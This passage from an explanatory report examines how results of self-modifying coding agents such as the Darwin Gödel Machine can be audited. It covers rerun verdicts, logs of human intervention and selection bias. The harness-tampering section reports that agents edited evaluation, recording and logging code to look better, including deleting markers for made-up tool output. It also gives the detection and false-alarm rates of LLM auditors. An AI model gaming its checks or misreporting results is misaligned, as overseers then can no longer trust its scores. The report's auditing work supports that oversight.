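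Neither of the two changed the outcome. The DGM's best version solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and the instability cut this lead to 12 tasks at most. The full system still ranked first with 100 of 200 tasks solved, followed by the control with the seed as editor with 23 of 59 and the control without an archive with 14 of 60.

A further 23 evaluations (1.19%) differed from the archive in all six runs. Seven were on the Astropy task with the revised test list. Nine were on two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web address that the original runs could reach but the isolated containers could not. The last seven were on one Django task that the archive recorded as failed but that now passed every time. Ding and colleagues could not identify why.

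A coauthor then repeated all 11,574 runs on another machine. Those seven Django evaluations, which had passed in all 42 runs on the first machine, failed in all 42 on the second, with database errors like the ones in the archive. The commits, patch checksums and exit codes were the same on both machines, so the difference came from something those fields don't record. Apparently, a result can repeat six times on one computer and still be specific to that computer. Ding and colleagues had required every original disagreement to recur on the second machine, so the replication failed by their standard, but the best version and the order of the variants didn't change.

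Both results also held when Ding and colleagues applied all 23 disagreements at once, but this was partly luck. The best version from the control with the seed as editor would have matched or beaten the full system with seven more successes. But 22 of the 23 disagreements involved the full system and none involved that control, and they cancelled out for the top two versions. In a run with closer scores, the same amount of disagreement could have changed the winner.

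The 13-task lead was public before the study began, so this was a fairly easy test for the DGM to pass. It was still worth doing because people outside the original team have now reproduced almost all of the verdicts behind the published 50.0%, which is true of very few agent results.

### Released files age

The archive was less than a year and a half old when Ding and colleagues studied it, but it had already become harder to use. They could regrade it because Zhang and colleagues had named the exact version of the grading software in their setup instructions. The August 2026 version rejected all 6,006 logs because they lacked the markers it requires around the test output. After Ding and colleagues added the markers, it gave the same verdicts as the older version.

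The test environments had changed too. SWE-bench runs each task in a container image, which is a saved copy of the operating system, the project and its dependencies. The maintainers had replaced all 200 images involved. With the rebuilt images, 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts changed (0.83%). Eight of these were Astropy evaluations that failed every time with the old images and passed every time with the new ones, which contain a different version of the test-running software. That software is a likely cause, though nobody has tested it in isolation. If the record had identified the images only as "latest", outsiders couldn't have distinguished these changes from errors in the original result.

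Outsiders can also introduce errors when they rebuild an environment. In a separate study of a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Ding and colleagues built an offline store of software dependencies from each task's reference solution. The reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks tested. But of 15 other patches that the official tests had accepted, six failed because the store lacked the dependency versions they needed, and all six passed once they had those versions. These tasks were already considered likely to cause problems, so 6 in 15 is not a typical rate. Still, the failures show that an auditor should test a rebuilt environment on several accepted solutions, not only the reference.

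### What rerunning the tests can't show

Ding and colleagues kept the search history fixed, put new verdicts into the old record, and asked which of the existing versions would have won. In a live run, a different verdict can also change which versions are created.

The DGM's formula for choosing parents shows how easily one changed verdict could alter the rest of a run. A childless version that solves three of its first ten tasks has a weight of 0.12 in the draw, and solving a fourth would more than double that to 0.27. If the draw then picked a different parent, the children, proposals and archive would differ from then on. Verdicts were stable enough that the tests themselves would rarely cause such a change. The larger source of chance is the language model, which would write a different patch if asked again, and rerunning saved patches can't measure that variation. To find out whether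 the DGM would reach 50% a second time, someone would have to run the search again.

The study also kept the recorded scores of 4,077 evaluations without rerunning them. This is a smaller worry, since any of those versions from a lower-ranked variant would need at least ten more successes to match the best version of a higher-ranked one. The archive also covers only three variants. Zhang and colleagues report a fourth, which always chose the highest-scoring version as the parent and reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, but outsiders can't check that figure from the archive.

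### A selection rule that doesn't match the logs

Ding and colleagues also hoped to examine the search's intermediate decisions, but they could not reconstruct them from the record. According to the released code, a version must solve at least four of its first ten tasks before it attempts the larger set. Of the 89 retained versions other than the seeds, 38 have fewer than four recorded successes on those ten tasks. Ding and colleagues concluded that the recorded history conflicts with the released threshold and left the intermediate decisions out of the study.

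The 38 versions may not all conflict with the rule. A version can enter the archive with a poor score, so one that solved two tasks and did not go on to the larger set would be consistent with the rule. Ding and colleagues don't say how many of the 38 went on to the larger set, a number that would measure the conflict directly.

The cause is unknown, but there are several ordinary possible explanations. The latest commit to the released code dates from August 13, 2025, while the archive of logs was last changed on May 23, so the code may be newer than the run. The rule may also not have applied to SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues' paper describes the first ten SWE-bench tasks as a check that a version can still edit code, and it mentions a 40% threshold at that stage only for Polyglot. If the run followed the paper, a version with two successes could have continued without breaking any rule.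 It is also possible that the ten tasks in the logs are not the ten that the code refers to.

A dated entry recording the rule for further testing in force when the run began, with its threshold and list of tasks, would have settled the matter. In the typed log, this entry would look like `rule_1` in the worked example, and any later change would have its own entry, like `rule_2`. A team that doesn't want a typed log could get most of the benefit by noting the git commit of the search program at the start of the run and publishing that commit. Anyone could then read the threshold from the code that ran.

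The mismatch affects the account of how the search found the best version, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 50.0%, since that score depends on the version's own patches. The number of tasks a version attempts affects how noisy its score is, and therefore its chance of becoming a parent, as well as how much money the run spends on it. Someone who downloads the code today and repeats the experiment may also unknowingly run a different search from the one in the paper.

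### Searching the code for edits that distort the result

Wang, Zhang and Shao read the agent's own code, which rerunning the tests does not examine. They call a change "harness tampering" if it makes an agent look better without making it more capable, or if it breaks a rule the harness should follow. They sort each case by where it happens and what goes wrong.

There are five places. Execution is the running of an agent version, and evaluation turns the output into a score. Selection decides which versions to keep, recording saves the results and decisions, and propagation passes code, memory or records to later iterations. The seven obligations that an edit can violate are:

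| Obligation | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion that someone draws from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the procedure that governs the computation or decision |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within what is permitted |
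| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right source, run and version |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing when a decision depends on it |

If an edit leaves the saved score different from the computed one, for example, the place is recording and the obligation is representational fidelity.

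Wang and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to classify an edit by comparing the code before and after it, so their definition of tampering doesn't depend on what the model intended or on whether the edit helped. This is sensible, because a list of changed lines doesn't show intent. But "tampering" is a stronger word than the definition supports, because an accidental bug counts if it makes a record wrong, and an edit can count without changing the reported score.

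### How accurate the auditor was

Real code changes don't come with labels showing which ones violate an obligation, so Wang and colleagues created labeled examples. They took recorded changes from the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. For each change, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. The two edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. Because Sol wrote both edits, an auditor couldn't easily identify the violation by recognizing Sol's style.

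The test set had 1,765 examples in which the auditor had to judge a specified piece of code, and 1,801 in which it had to find the problem by itself. On the easier task, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at 90.4%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, reached 89.6%. Finding the problem was harder, and the auditors differed more:

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
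|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The trained Qwen model flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate is of little use. Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real runs because of its price. Luna costs about 3% as much as Sol and finds most of the same problems, so it is reasonable for screening, but it misses a quarter of planted cases and sometimes raises false alarms.

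Wang and colleagues report human quality checks on a subset of the planted edits, and they inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real code by hand. They leave the results of both checks to the supplementary materials. The paper itself gives neither the sample sizes nor the share of Luna's findings that a person confirmed, which is the study's most important number for the real runs.

### What Luna flagged

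The audit covered the main runs of five systems but not their controls. The systems were the DGM, Hyperagents, AFlow, ADAS (in which a fixed agent keeps writing new agents) and ScientistOne (an automated research system). Wang and colleagues treat ScientistOne as a boundary case because it changes the files it works on but not its own harness. Luna examined one iteration at a time.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
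|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not recoverable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the number of findings in the best agent's lineage, averaged over runs. In the DGM and Hyperagents, some findings appeared within the first ten iterations and remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. If these findings are real, an early bad edit is more serious than a late one, because every descendant may inherit it. The main text doesn't explain how Wang and colleagues checked whether a later edit had undone an earlier one. Longer lineages also give an auditor more chances to raise a false alarm, which would widen the gap between long and short runs.

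### How far false alarms weaken these figures

The 6.3% false-positive rate is the chance of flagging one harmless edit, while the 63.1% is the share of iterations with at least one flag. Because a single iteration can contain many edits, a 6.3% rate per edit could produce false flags in a larger share of iterations.

Suppose that a share p of iterations contains one tampering edit, that every iteration also contains k harmless edits as confusing as the planted ones, and that Luna judges each edit independently. Then:

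share of iterations flagged = 1 − (1 − 0.749p) × 0.937^k

Luna flagged 63.1% of the DGM's iterations, but the tampering rate this implies (p) depends on the number of confusing but harmless edits per iteration (k). With one such edit, about 81% of iterations would involve tampering, which is more than Luna flagged because Luna also misses cases. The implied rate falls to 65% with five such edits, 39% with ten and 3% with fifteen. The published numbers are therefore compatible with tampering in most iterations of the DGM or in almost none.

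The low end is unlikely, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless planted edits to look suspicious, and few changes to a file viewer or a prompt would be that confusing. The same auditor also flagged only 18.3% of AFlow's iterations, which is some evidence against many false alarms, although AFlow's changes may simply be smaller. There is independent evidence that the problem occurs, since agents in the DGM's side experiment deleted the markers for made-up tool output. But the 63.1% is best read as the share of iterations that a person should look at, not as an estimate of how many were tampered with. The ranking of the five systems may partly reflect how much code each one changes at a time.

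The breakdown by type is even weaker. Wang and colleagues report that 30% of findings in the DGM were in recording, while 59% of those in Hyperagents were in evaluation. When Luna had to find planted tampering by itself, it found the edit and identified the right place in only 40.2% of cases, and the right obligation in 46.0%. It identified the wrong place for nearly half of the edits it found.

It is also unclear how many findings affected a published score. In both the DGM and Hyperagents, people had put the official scoring out of the agents' reach, so many findings may concern checks and logs inside the agent's own program. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign that agents had memorized the hidden tests. This is consistent with the audit, because a misleading log entry would count as a finding for Luna but was not what Zhang and colleagues were looking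 for.

One way to find out would be to remove a flagged edit, rerun the tests and compare the results. Ding and colleagues tried something similar on the patches in the DGM's archive. These patches are the agents' answers to tasks, not changes to the agents themselves. They took 59 successful answers that touched files capable of affecting how tests run, removed the changes to those files and reran the tests once. Fifty-three still passed. The other six failed, but the same six had also failed in reruns with the changes left in. Without that comparison, an auditor could easily have wrongly reported the six as cheating.

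The same check turned up another source of false alarms. Of the 6,006 archived answers, 1,291 changed a file of this kind, and in 1,203 of those the only such changes matched lines that the benchmark's setup commands insert. The agent probably didn't write most of these lines, though a text match doesn't prove who did. Recording the author of each edit in the archive would have removed this uncertainty.

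### What each kind of record made checkable

| Released material | What outsiders could check | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, test output and verdicts | Whether verdicts recur, and which recorded version did best | Whether a new search would do as well |
| Exact versions of the grader and test environments | Whether changed software explains a changed verdict | Differences between machines that nobody had recorded |
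| Code before and after each change | Which edits deserve suspicion | Whether a suspicious edit raised the score, unless they could also run both versions |
| Links from each version to its parent | When an edit entered the best agent's lineage | The same for ADAS, whose release lacks enough data to rebuild the links |
| Search code without the commit used for the run | What the released rules are | Whether the run followed them |

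The DGM's release allowed more outside checking than its README suggests. The README lists no lineage file, yet Wang and colleagues could still trace the best agent's parents, and Ding and colleagues could test the headline result more than a year later on machines the original team had never used. Large releases still left out the rule for further testing and the parent links in ADAS, small pieces of information that the software must have had while it ran and that would have taken almost no effort to save. Neither Wang's team nor Ding's examined human interventions.

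## What counts as a human intervention?

An auditor checking the DGM team's statement that nobody intervened in the run would first need to know what the team would have counted as an intervention. Researchers disagree about how to define the term. A narrow definition includes only instructions someone gives the agent during the run. A broad one also includes bug fixes, restarts, changes to the budget or scoring rules, and the choice of what to report.

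There are good reasons to use the narrow definition. Readers mostly want to know whether the agent came up with its own improvements, and a person who restarts a crashed server hasn't given it any ideas. If every restart counted as an intervention, hardly any two-week run could be called autonomous, and the word would stop being useful.

People can steer a run without telling the agent anything, as Ana did in the worked example when she lowered the admission threshold.

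### The same run, counted three ways

The following run is invented. A team plans 30 iterations, and nobody writes to the agent after the start.

| Day | What happens | Instruction to the agent? | Changes what the run does next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The disk fills up and the run stops. Ben clears space and restarts from the last saved state, losing a version that was halfway through its tests | No | Yes |
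| 3 | Ben sees that the scoring script fails correct answers that take over 10 minutes, and raises the limit to 20 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Ben watches the scores for an hour and does nothing | No | No |
| 5 | Scores are still rising at iteration 30, so Priya pays for ten more iterations | No | Yes |
| 7 | The team reports the version from iteration 33, because the top scorer costs twice as much to run | No | No, the run is over |

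Under the narrow definition, the run had no interventions. It had three if we count every human action that changed what the run did next, and four if we also count the choice of what to report. The team could write "without human intervention" in good faith, even though the version it reports exists only because Priya paid for more iterations.

An intervention log should cover the three actions that changed the run. The choice on day 7 needs a separate record because it can't affect anything the agent did. Choosing among whole runs is a larger problem of the same kind. Ben's hour of watching doesn't need an entry.

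It helps to give each entry a type:

- **Instruction:** someone gives the agent advice, a correction or a new goal.
- **Approval:** someone allows or refuses a step that the agent proposed.
- **Continuation:** someone resumes or restarts a run that has stopped.
- **Repair:** someone fixes a bug in the tools, the test environment or the search program.
- **Resource change:** someone alters the budget, the number of iterations or the model.
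- **Rule change:** someone alters the scoring, the admission rule or the choice of parents.

One action can have two types. Ben's new time limit was both a repair and a rule change. If the log records each action's type, the team can define interventions broadly in its records and still make a narrow claim in its paper, such as "no instructions and no approvals, but one restart, one change to the scoring and one extension".

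### A log of inputs by type

Fujimura (2026) used a log of this kind in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. An AI agent chose a research question, carried out the study and wrote the paper, though this was not a self-modifying run. A second AI agent, the management agent, started each session and passed on messages. The records were append-only (new entries never replaced old ones) and listed every input from the human or the management agent by type.

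Over five runs, the logs contain no research advice and no requests for permission, but they do contain 19 other messages: 12 to resume after usage limits, two to resume after other stops, and five that relayed a review of the draft. Listing these messages lets readers see what the count of zero leaves out.

The relayed reviews were more important than the label suggests. They came from another AI agent, and the research agent adopted all 40 of their findings at least in part. In one run, it changed its main conclusion and conceded that it had not established the effect presented in the first draft. The agent did get help, but Fujimura's claim of no human research input holds because no person gave this advice.

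The strongest human influence may have come before these runs began. Fujimura changed the instructions repeatedly over 13 development runs. For the eleventh, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence inviting work on societal problems. The number of the agent's candidate questions about societal problems went from none to 14 out of 15. An intervention log that starts with the run would not include these changes, so readers also need the history of the instructions or, for a self-modifying run, the history of the seed agent and the search rules.

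### Interaction cards

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a shorter format called a "human-AI interaction card", a small table that lists in order what people asked or did and what the AI returned. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes results from Aletheia, an AI agent that writes and checks mathematical proofs. The researchers provide cards for three papers, and each card links to the raw prompts and outputs.

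They also grade each result by autonomy. Level H is primarily human work, level C is a collaboration with essential contributions from both sides, and level A is "essentially autonomous". A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates mathematical significance, so that a trivial result doesn't look impressive just because a machine found it alone.

Feng and colleagues describe one level A paper, which calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as having no human intervention, but its card lists three human queries. The first was for the constants for one family of groups, and each of the other two was for another family, sent after Aletheia had solved the previous one. Feng and colleagues don't count posing the questions as intervening, which is reasonable if each query started a new run. If all three belong to one run, though, the last two are instructions given partway through, which are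 interventions even under the narrow definition. A team that reports how many interventions it made therefore has to say where the run begins and ends.

The definition of level A rules out only "essential" human intervention. Feng and colleagues also give this level to solutions of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, although people corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them. Mathematicians had also sifted through 212 candidate answers to find the 13 that correctly addressed the intended problem.

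Cards are easy to read, but a summary written afterwards can lose details or get them wrong. The card for a paper on independent sets lists Gemini 3 Deep Think for a step that the main text credits to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It also leaves out a footnote's report that the mathematicians gave the harder question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Another card summarizes in five rows an exchange that Feng and colleagues elsewhere call too messy to replicate exactly. They suggest that authors should at least publish the most important raw prompts and outputs. A card backed by those seems a good way to summarize a log but would be a poor replacement for one.

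### Autonomy levels

The highest level of autonomy means different things on different scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, that level includes periodic human review and course correction. Someone who corrects the agent's course might well contribute something essential, which would move the same project from level A to level C on the DeepMind scale.

A single level for a whole project also hides differences between its parts. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an AI model for mathematics and search, rates its team's use of AI task by task. Running experiments and deployment reached level 4, where AI works independently toward goals that people set. The design of the model and its learning algorithms was around level 2 and never above level 3.

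According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that across its AI research as a whole, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work and AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, which means that AI agents do most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct course and approve the output.

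Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organization, object that such totals can conceal lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every project, with people doing much of the work in each, or it might lead every task in two projects and six tasks elsewhere. The company would report 26% in both cases. They propose that companies report a level for each category of task and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

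A report on a self-modifying run could likewise give separate levels for proposing changes, editing the code, testing versions, admitting them and repairing the system. Readers could then see, for example, that an agent edited its code alone while people maintained the tests. But because AL4 allows people to correct the agent's course, readers would still need the log to find out whether anyone did.

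### What computer scientists expect from disclosures

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists when authors should disclose their use of AI. The respondents rated 21 research tasks on a scale from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). They rated each task once with no mention of human involvement, once with high involvement and once with low involvement.

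The average rating was 2.95, with 4.02 for generating synthetic data, 3.54 for proposing hypotheses, 2.96 for writing or editing code, and 2.46 for finding relevant literature. Low human involvement raised ratings by about half a point, and high involvement lowered them by nearly as much. Ratings varied widely between respondents. Mohapatra and Pruthi recruited them through professional networks and mailing lists, so people with strong views on disclosure were probably more likely to respond.

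The survey is about disclosing AI's help to people, whereas a report on a self-modifying run needs to disclose people's help to the AI. Still, the respondents evidently cared how the work was divided, and 62% wanted a disclosure to describe human oversight. They also cared more about research design than about polishing the text. Nobody has asked them about self-modifying runs, but by analogy they might want more detail about a changed scoring rule than about a restart.

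Mohapatra and Pruthi then looked at 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025. Most mentioned editing the paper, which survey respondents had considered among the least important things to disclose. Editing may come up so often partly because more authors use AI for it than for anything else. While 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did so. Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained an identical three-paragraph statement. A paragraph about human intervention could easily become boilerplate too. An entry that records the time and the exact change is much harder to copy from someone else's paper.

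### What an entry should contain

Ben's entry for day 3 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 3, 14:10, during iteration 17 |
| Person or role | Ben, engineer |
| Trigger | Three answers timed out but passed when he ran them by hand. He had seen the scores so far |
| Exact change | Time limit in the scoring script raised from 600 to 1,200 seconds, with the commit |
| Affected versions | All versions tested from iteration 17 on. Nobody retested the seed or the earlier versions |
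| Would the run have stopped without it? | No |

The time and affected versions in the entry together reveal a problem that Ben may not have noticed. The seed had 10 minutes per task and the reported version had 20, so part of the gain may come from the longer limit. An auditor who reads the entry knows to retest the seed with the new limit. The exact change matters too, because nobody could set up that test from a note that reads "fixed timeout issue".

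For most purposes, the log can identify the actor by role instead of name, but it should say whether the actor was a person or a program. All 19 messages in Fujimura's runs came from the management agent, and if the log left out the sender, readers could think a person had sent them.

The trigger should include whether the person had seen the scores. Priya extended the run because the scores were rising. She might have let it end at iteration 30 if they had been flat, so the length of the run depended on how well it was going. If the team had decided on 40 iterations before the start, the agent could have produced exactly the same versions, but readers wouldn't have this reason for doubt.

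The last field separates actions that kept a run going from actions that steered it. Fujimura's 14 resumption messages would all get a yes, because the runs had stopped and would not have continued without them. Ben's new time limit gets a no, because the run would have continued and produced some result without it. Entries with a no generally deserve a closer look, but an action with a yes can still do harm. Ben's restart on day 2 was necessary, but the search lost a version because of it.

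### Why the number of interventions is a poor measure

The run with the fewest log entries isn't necessarily the most autonomous, because one change to a scoring rule can matter more than 14 routine messages telling the agent to resume. The count also depends on how people group their actions, since three fixes made in one sitting could be logged as one entry or three.

Teams can also lower the intervention count without making the agent more capable. A program that restarts the run after every crash replaces a dozen human continuations without making the agent more independent. A team can also abandon a run that needs a repair and start another with the repair already in place. The new run has no interventions, and the old one becomes a discarded run. If readers treated a low count as a mark of quality, they would reward both tricks and penalize teams that logged everything.

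Approvals are especially hard to interpret. A log with 50 approvals could describe a person who considered every proposal or one who just clicked "yes" 50 times. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favor. For important decisions at AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping in some deliberately flawed proposals and seeing how many of them people reject. A team whose run depends on approvals could try the same test beforehand.

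Human time is another possible measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, includes how researchers spend their time among its metrics. Hours would at least distinguish a week of debugging from a single restart. But they measure labor better than influence, since a person can change an admission threshold in ten seconds.

### Finding out what an intervention did

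A good log shows what someone changed and which versions followed, but not what would have happened without the change. Fujimura recorded the reason for every change to the instructions, but says only that the shifts in topic coincided with those changes, because other parts of the instructions, and sometimes the model, also changed.

The run record can sometimes show that an intervention had no effect. If no answer tested after Ben's change took between 10 and 20 minutes, the new limit didn't affect any verdicts, and the search would have made the same choices without it. If any did, the record shows where the run could have gone differently, but not what would have happened under the old limit.

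To estimate the effect, the team would have to return to the saved state just before the intervention and continue the run several times with the change and several times without it. One continuation of each kind isn't enough, because the language model's answers vary. With n continuations of each kind:

effect = average final score with the change − average final score without it

standard error = s × √(2/n)

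Here s is the standard deviation of the final scores, which was 2.3 points in the DGM's three repeats on Polyglot. If that figure applied here, three continuations of each kind would give a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points. The team would need about 21 of each for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Continuations that share the first half of a run may vary less than whole runs, and they cost less, but few teams could afford this comparison for every entry. It makes sense to reserve it for rule changes that come shortly before a large gain, and to describe the effect of every other intervention as unknown.

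### The burden of logging and the limits of memory

Logging interventions usually takes little work because there are few to record. The invented run had three entries, and Fujimura's five runs had 19 messages in total. Each entry takes a few minutes to write. Remembering to write it is harder, particularly for someone clearing a full disk at two in the morning.

A log written from memory at the end of a run is unlikely to be accurate. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people did writing and idea-generation tasks alone, with AI or with a mixture of the two. A week later, participants often misremembered whether an idea or sentence had been theirs or the AI's, and they made the most mistakes after mixed work.

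A structured form helps people report their AI use a little more completely. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had 31 academics write a statement about their use of AI with and without DAISY, a form that asks about each kind of use. With the form, the statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the criteria for completeness, though a complete statement can still be wrong. In earlier design sessions, some of the academics, mostly specialists in human-computer interaction, had imagined tools that would log AI use as it happened, while others only wanted something easy to fill in.

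Software could do most of the logging for a self-modifying run. If people can reach the run only through one console, the console can save every command with its time and account, and the run's files can be committed to git after each session. Together these record the time, the person and the exact change. The run record supplies the affected versions, so a person has to add only the trigger and whether the run would have stopped without the intervention. The console could prompt for both before it carries out the command, while the person still remembers the reason.

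The agent under study shouldn't keep this log. In three of Fujimura's runs, the software condensed the research agent's conversation to save space. The agent then mistook an old resumption message for a new one, so it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The error did no harm because every run finished at least 15 minutes early, but Fujimura took all the times from the management agent's records instead.

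The log can capture informal help when it leads to an action. A colleague may remark over lunch that the time limit looks short, and no software will record the conversation. Once a run has started, though, the remark can affect it only if somebody acts on it. The console records that action, and Ben can mention the colleague under the trigger. Automatic capture misses decisions not to act. If a colleague talks Priya out of stopping a run that looks hopeless, she types no command, so nothing is logged. The team can limit this problem by writing down before the start when it would stop a run, so that readers can notice when it didn't.

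## How discarded runs and unequal compute change a reported gain

A run's result can be inflated even if its intervention log is empty. The search picks the version with the highest score, the team may pick the run with the highest score, and a high score is partly luck. A larger compute budget also allows more tries. With the right numbers, a reader can estimate how much each of these contributes to a gain.

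### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a search produces k agent versions that are all equally good. Each version attempts n tasks and solves any one of them with probability p. The result on a single task has a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of tasks solved has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With a few dozen tasks, the scores follow a bell curve closely enough to write each one as

score = p + Z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

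where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best version is simply the one with the largest Z. If c(k) is the expected maximum of k such draws, then on average

best score − p ≈ c(k) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If every version has a true success rate of 30% and is tested on 60 tasks, the standard error is 5.9 points. The best of ten versions will score about 39% by chance, and the best of 80 about 44%.

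| Versions (k) | c(k) | Points above 30%, with 60 tasks | Points above 30%, with 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 14.4 | 7.9 |

The effect is usually smaller in a real search. If some versions really are better, the winner is more likely to be one of them, and luck contributes less to its score. All versions also tend to attempt the same tasks, including some that every version solves and some that none can. Suppose that every version solves 12 of the 60 tasks, fails another 36, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 12. The true rate is still 30%, but only 12 results can vary, so the standard deviation falls to 2.9 points and the best of 80 versions scores about 37%. A team can measure how much its scores vary by testing one version several times on the same tasks.

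Very short tests are even less reliable. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-modifying system (HGM) that chooses, after each result, between creating a new version and testing an existing one on another task. Many versions succeeded on their first ten tasks, but their success rates fell quickly as more results came in. This was partly because easy tasks finish sooner, so a version's first results come mostly from easy tasks. The bias was barely noticeable after 50 tasks.

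HGM picks its final version in a sensible way. It estimates the range of plausible success rates for each version from its results, then ranks versions by a percentile of that range, apparently the first. A version that has solved four out of four tasks scores about 40%, and one that has solved 40 out of 60 scores about 52%. This prevents a version from winning on a few lucky results, but luck still has some effect on the choice between well-tested versions.

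### What a fresh test set repairs

The simplest correction is to choose a version, then test it on tasks that the search never used. Luck doesn't carry over to new tasks, so the winner from 80 equal versions would fall from about 44% to about 30%. A fresh test also removes any gain from edits that happen to suit the search's tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping benchmarks. The version that the DGM had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the seed. No Polyglot result had influenced the choice of that version, so this gain of nearly 15 points contains no selection effect. The reverse swap gave weaker evidence of a gain. The version evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the seed, and if both attempted 200 tasks, chance could easily produce that difference. The headline Polyglot score of 30.7% comes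 from the full benchmark, which includes the 50 tasks that guided the search, so the score on the remaining tasks was probably a little lower.

HGM's largest run, with 8,000 evaluations, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 8.2 points. On the 207 tasks that are in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, but not in Verified, the score rose 5.3 points, from 34.8% to 40.1%. Wang and colleagues also report that the final version beat SWE-agent, a human-designed agent using the same language model, which scored 39.6% on these tasks. That works out to 83 tasks solved by HGM's agent and 82 by SWE-agent.

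A test set is no longer fresh once someone uses it to choose between agents. If a team tests the final versions of five runs on it and reports the highest score, selection again biases the reported score upward. Scores on fresh tasks are also noisy; for example, a 30% score on 60 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. Readers also can't tell from these scores whether the agent was given a weak starting point, or whether it uses more compute per task than the seed did.

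### Discarded versions and discarded runs

To correct for selection within a run, a reader needs to know how many versions the search scored, how many tasks each one attempted and what rule was used to pick the winner. The scores of the discarded versions also help, because they show how much the versions really differed. Versions that can't edit code add little to the selection effect because they have almost no chance of winning. Excluding them leaves about 41 candidates in the DGM's SWE-bench run. If all 41 had been no better than the seed, at 20%, the best of them would have scored about 26% on 200 tasks, so picking the luckiest version can't explain a score of 50%.

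The same formula works for whole runs. The best of m runs exceeds the average run by about c(m) × s, where s is the standard deviation of the final scores. The reader needs the number of runs the team started, the final score of each, and when and why the team abandoned any of them. Dropping a run because its scores looked disappointing is selection, even if the team thinks of it as debugging, whereas dropping one because a disk failed before anyone saw a score does no harm.

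Readers need this list even when a paper includes a fresh test of the reported agent. The test measures how good that agent is, which may be all a user cares about. But a paper about a method usually claims that the method tends to produce good agents, and readers can't judge that claim without seeing the runs that failed to produce one.

In the DGM's three repeats on Polyglot, the standard deviation s was 2.3 points, so the best of five runs would beat the average by about 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues give only the mean (40.7%) and standard deviation, but on a 50-task test the only three scores that fit both figures are 38%, 42% and 42%. The headline run scored 38.0%, so the team appears to have reported its weakest run, or one no better, rather than cherry-picking its best. This would have been easier to notice if the paper had listed the three scores.

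Three runs give only a rough estimate of s, though. If final scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for s runs from 1.2 to 14.5 points. The paper reports no repeat runs for SWE-bench.

No formula applies when people choose outputs by judgement, because the strength of the selection depends on what they were looking for. Readers then need the number of candidates and the rule for choosing. The Aletheia team reported that its 13 suitable answers came from 212 candidates, so readers know that only about 6% succeeded.

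### Comparing the DGM's variants

Zhang and colleagues support their claim that the DGM needs both self-editing agents and an archive by comparing the best SWE-bench score of each variant. In the files that Ding and colleagues re-executed, the full system's best score was 100 of 200 tasks. The best score was 23 of 59 without self-improvement, where the seed made every edit, and 14 of 60 without open-ended exploration, where there was no archive.

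For two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)
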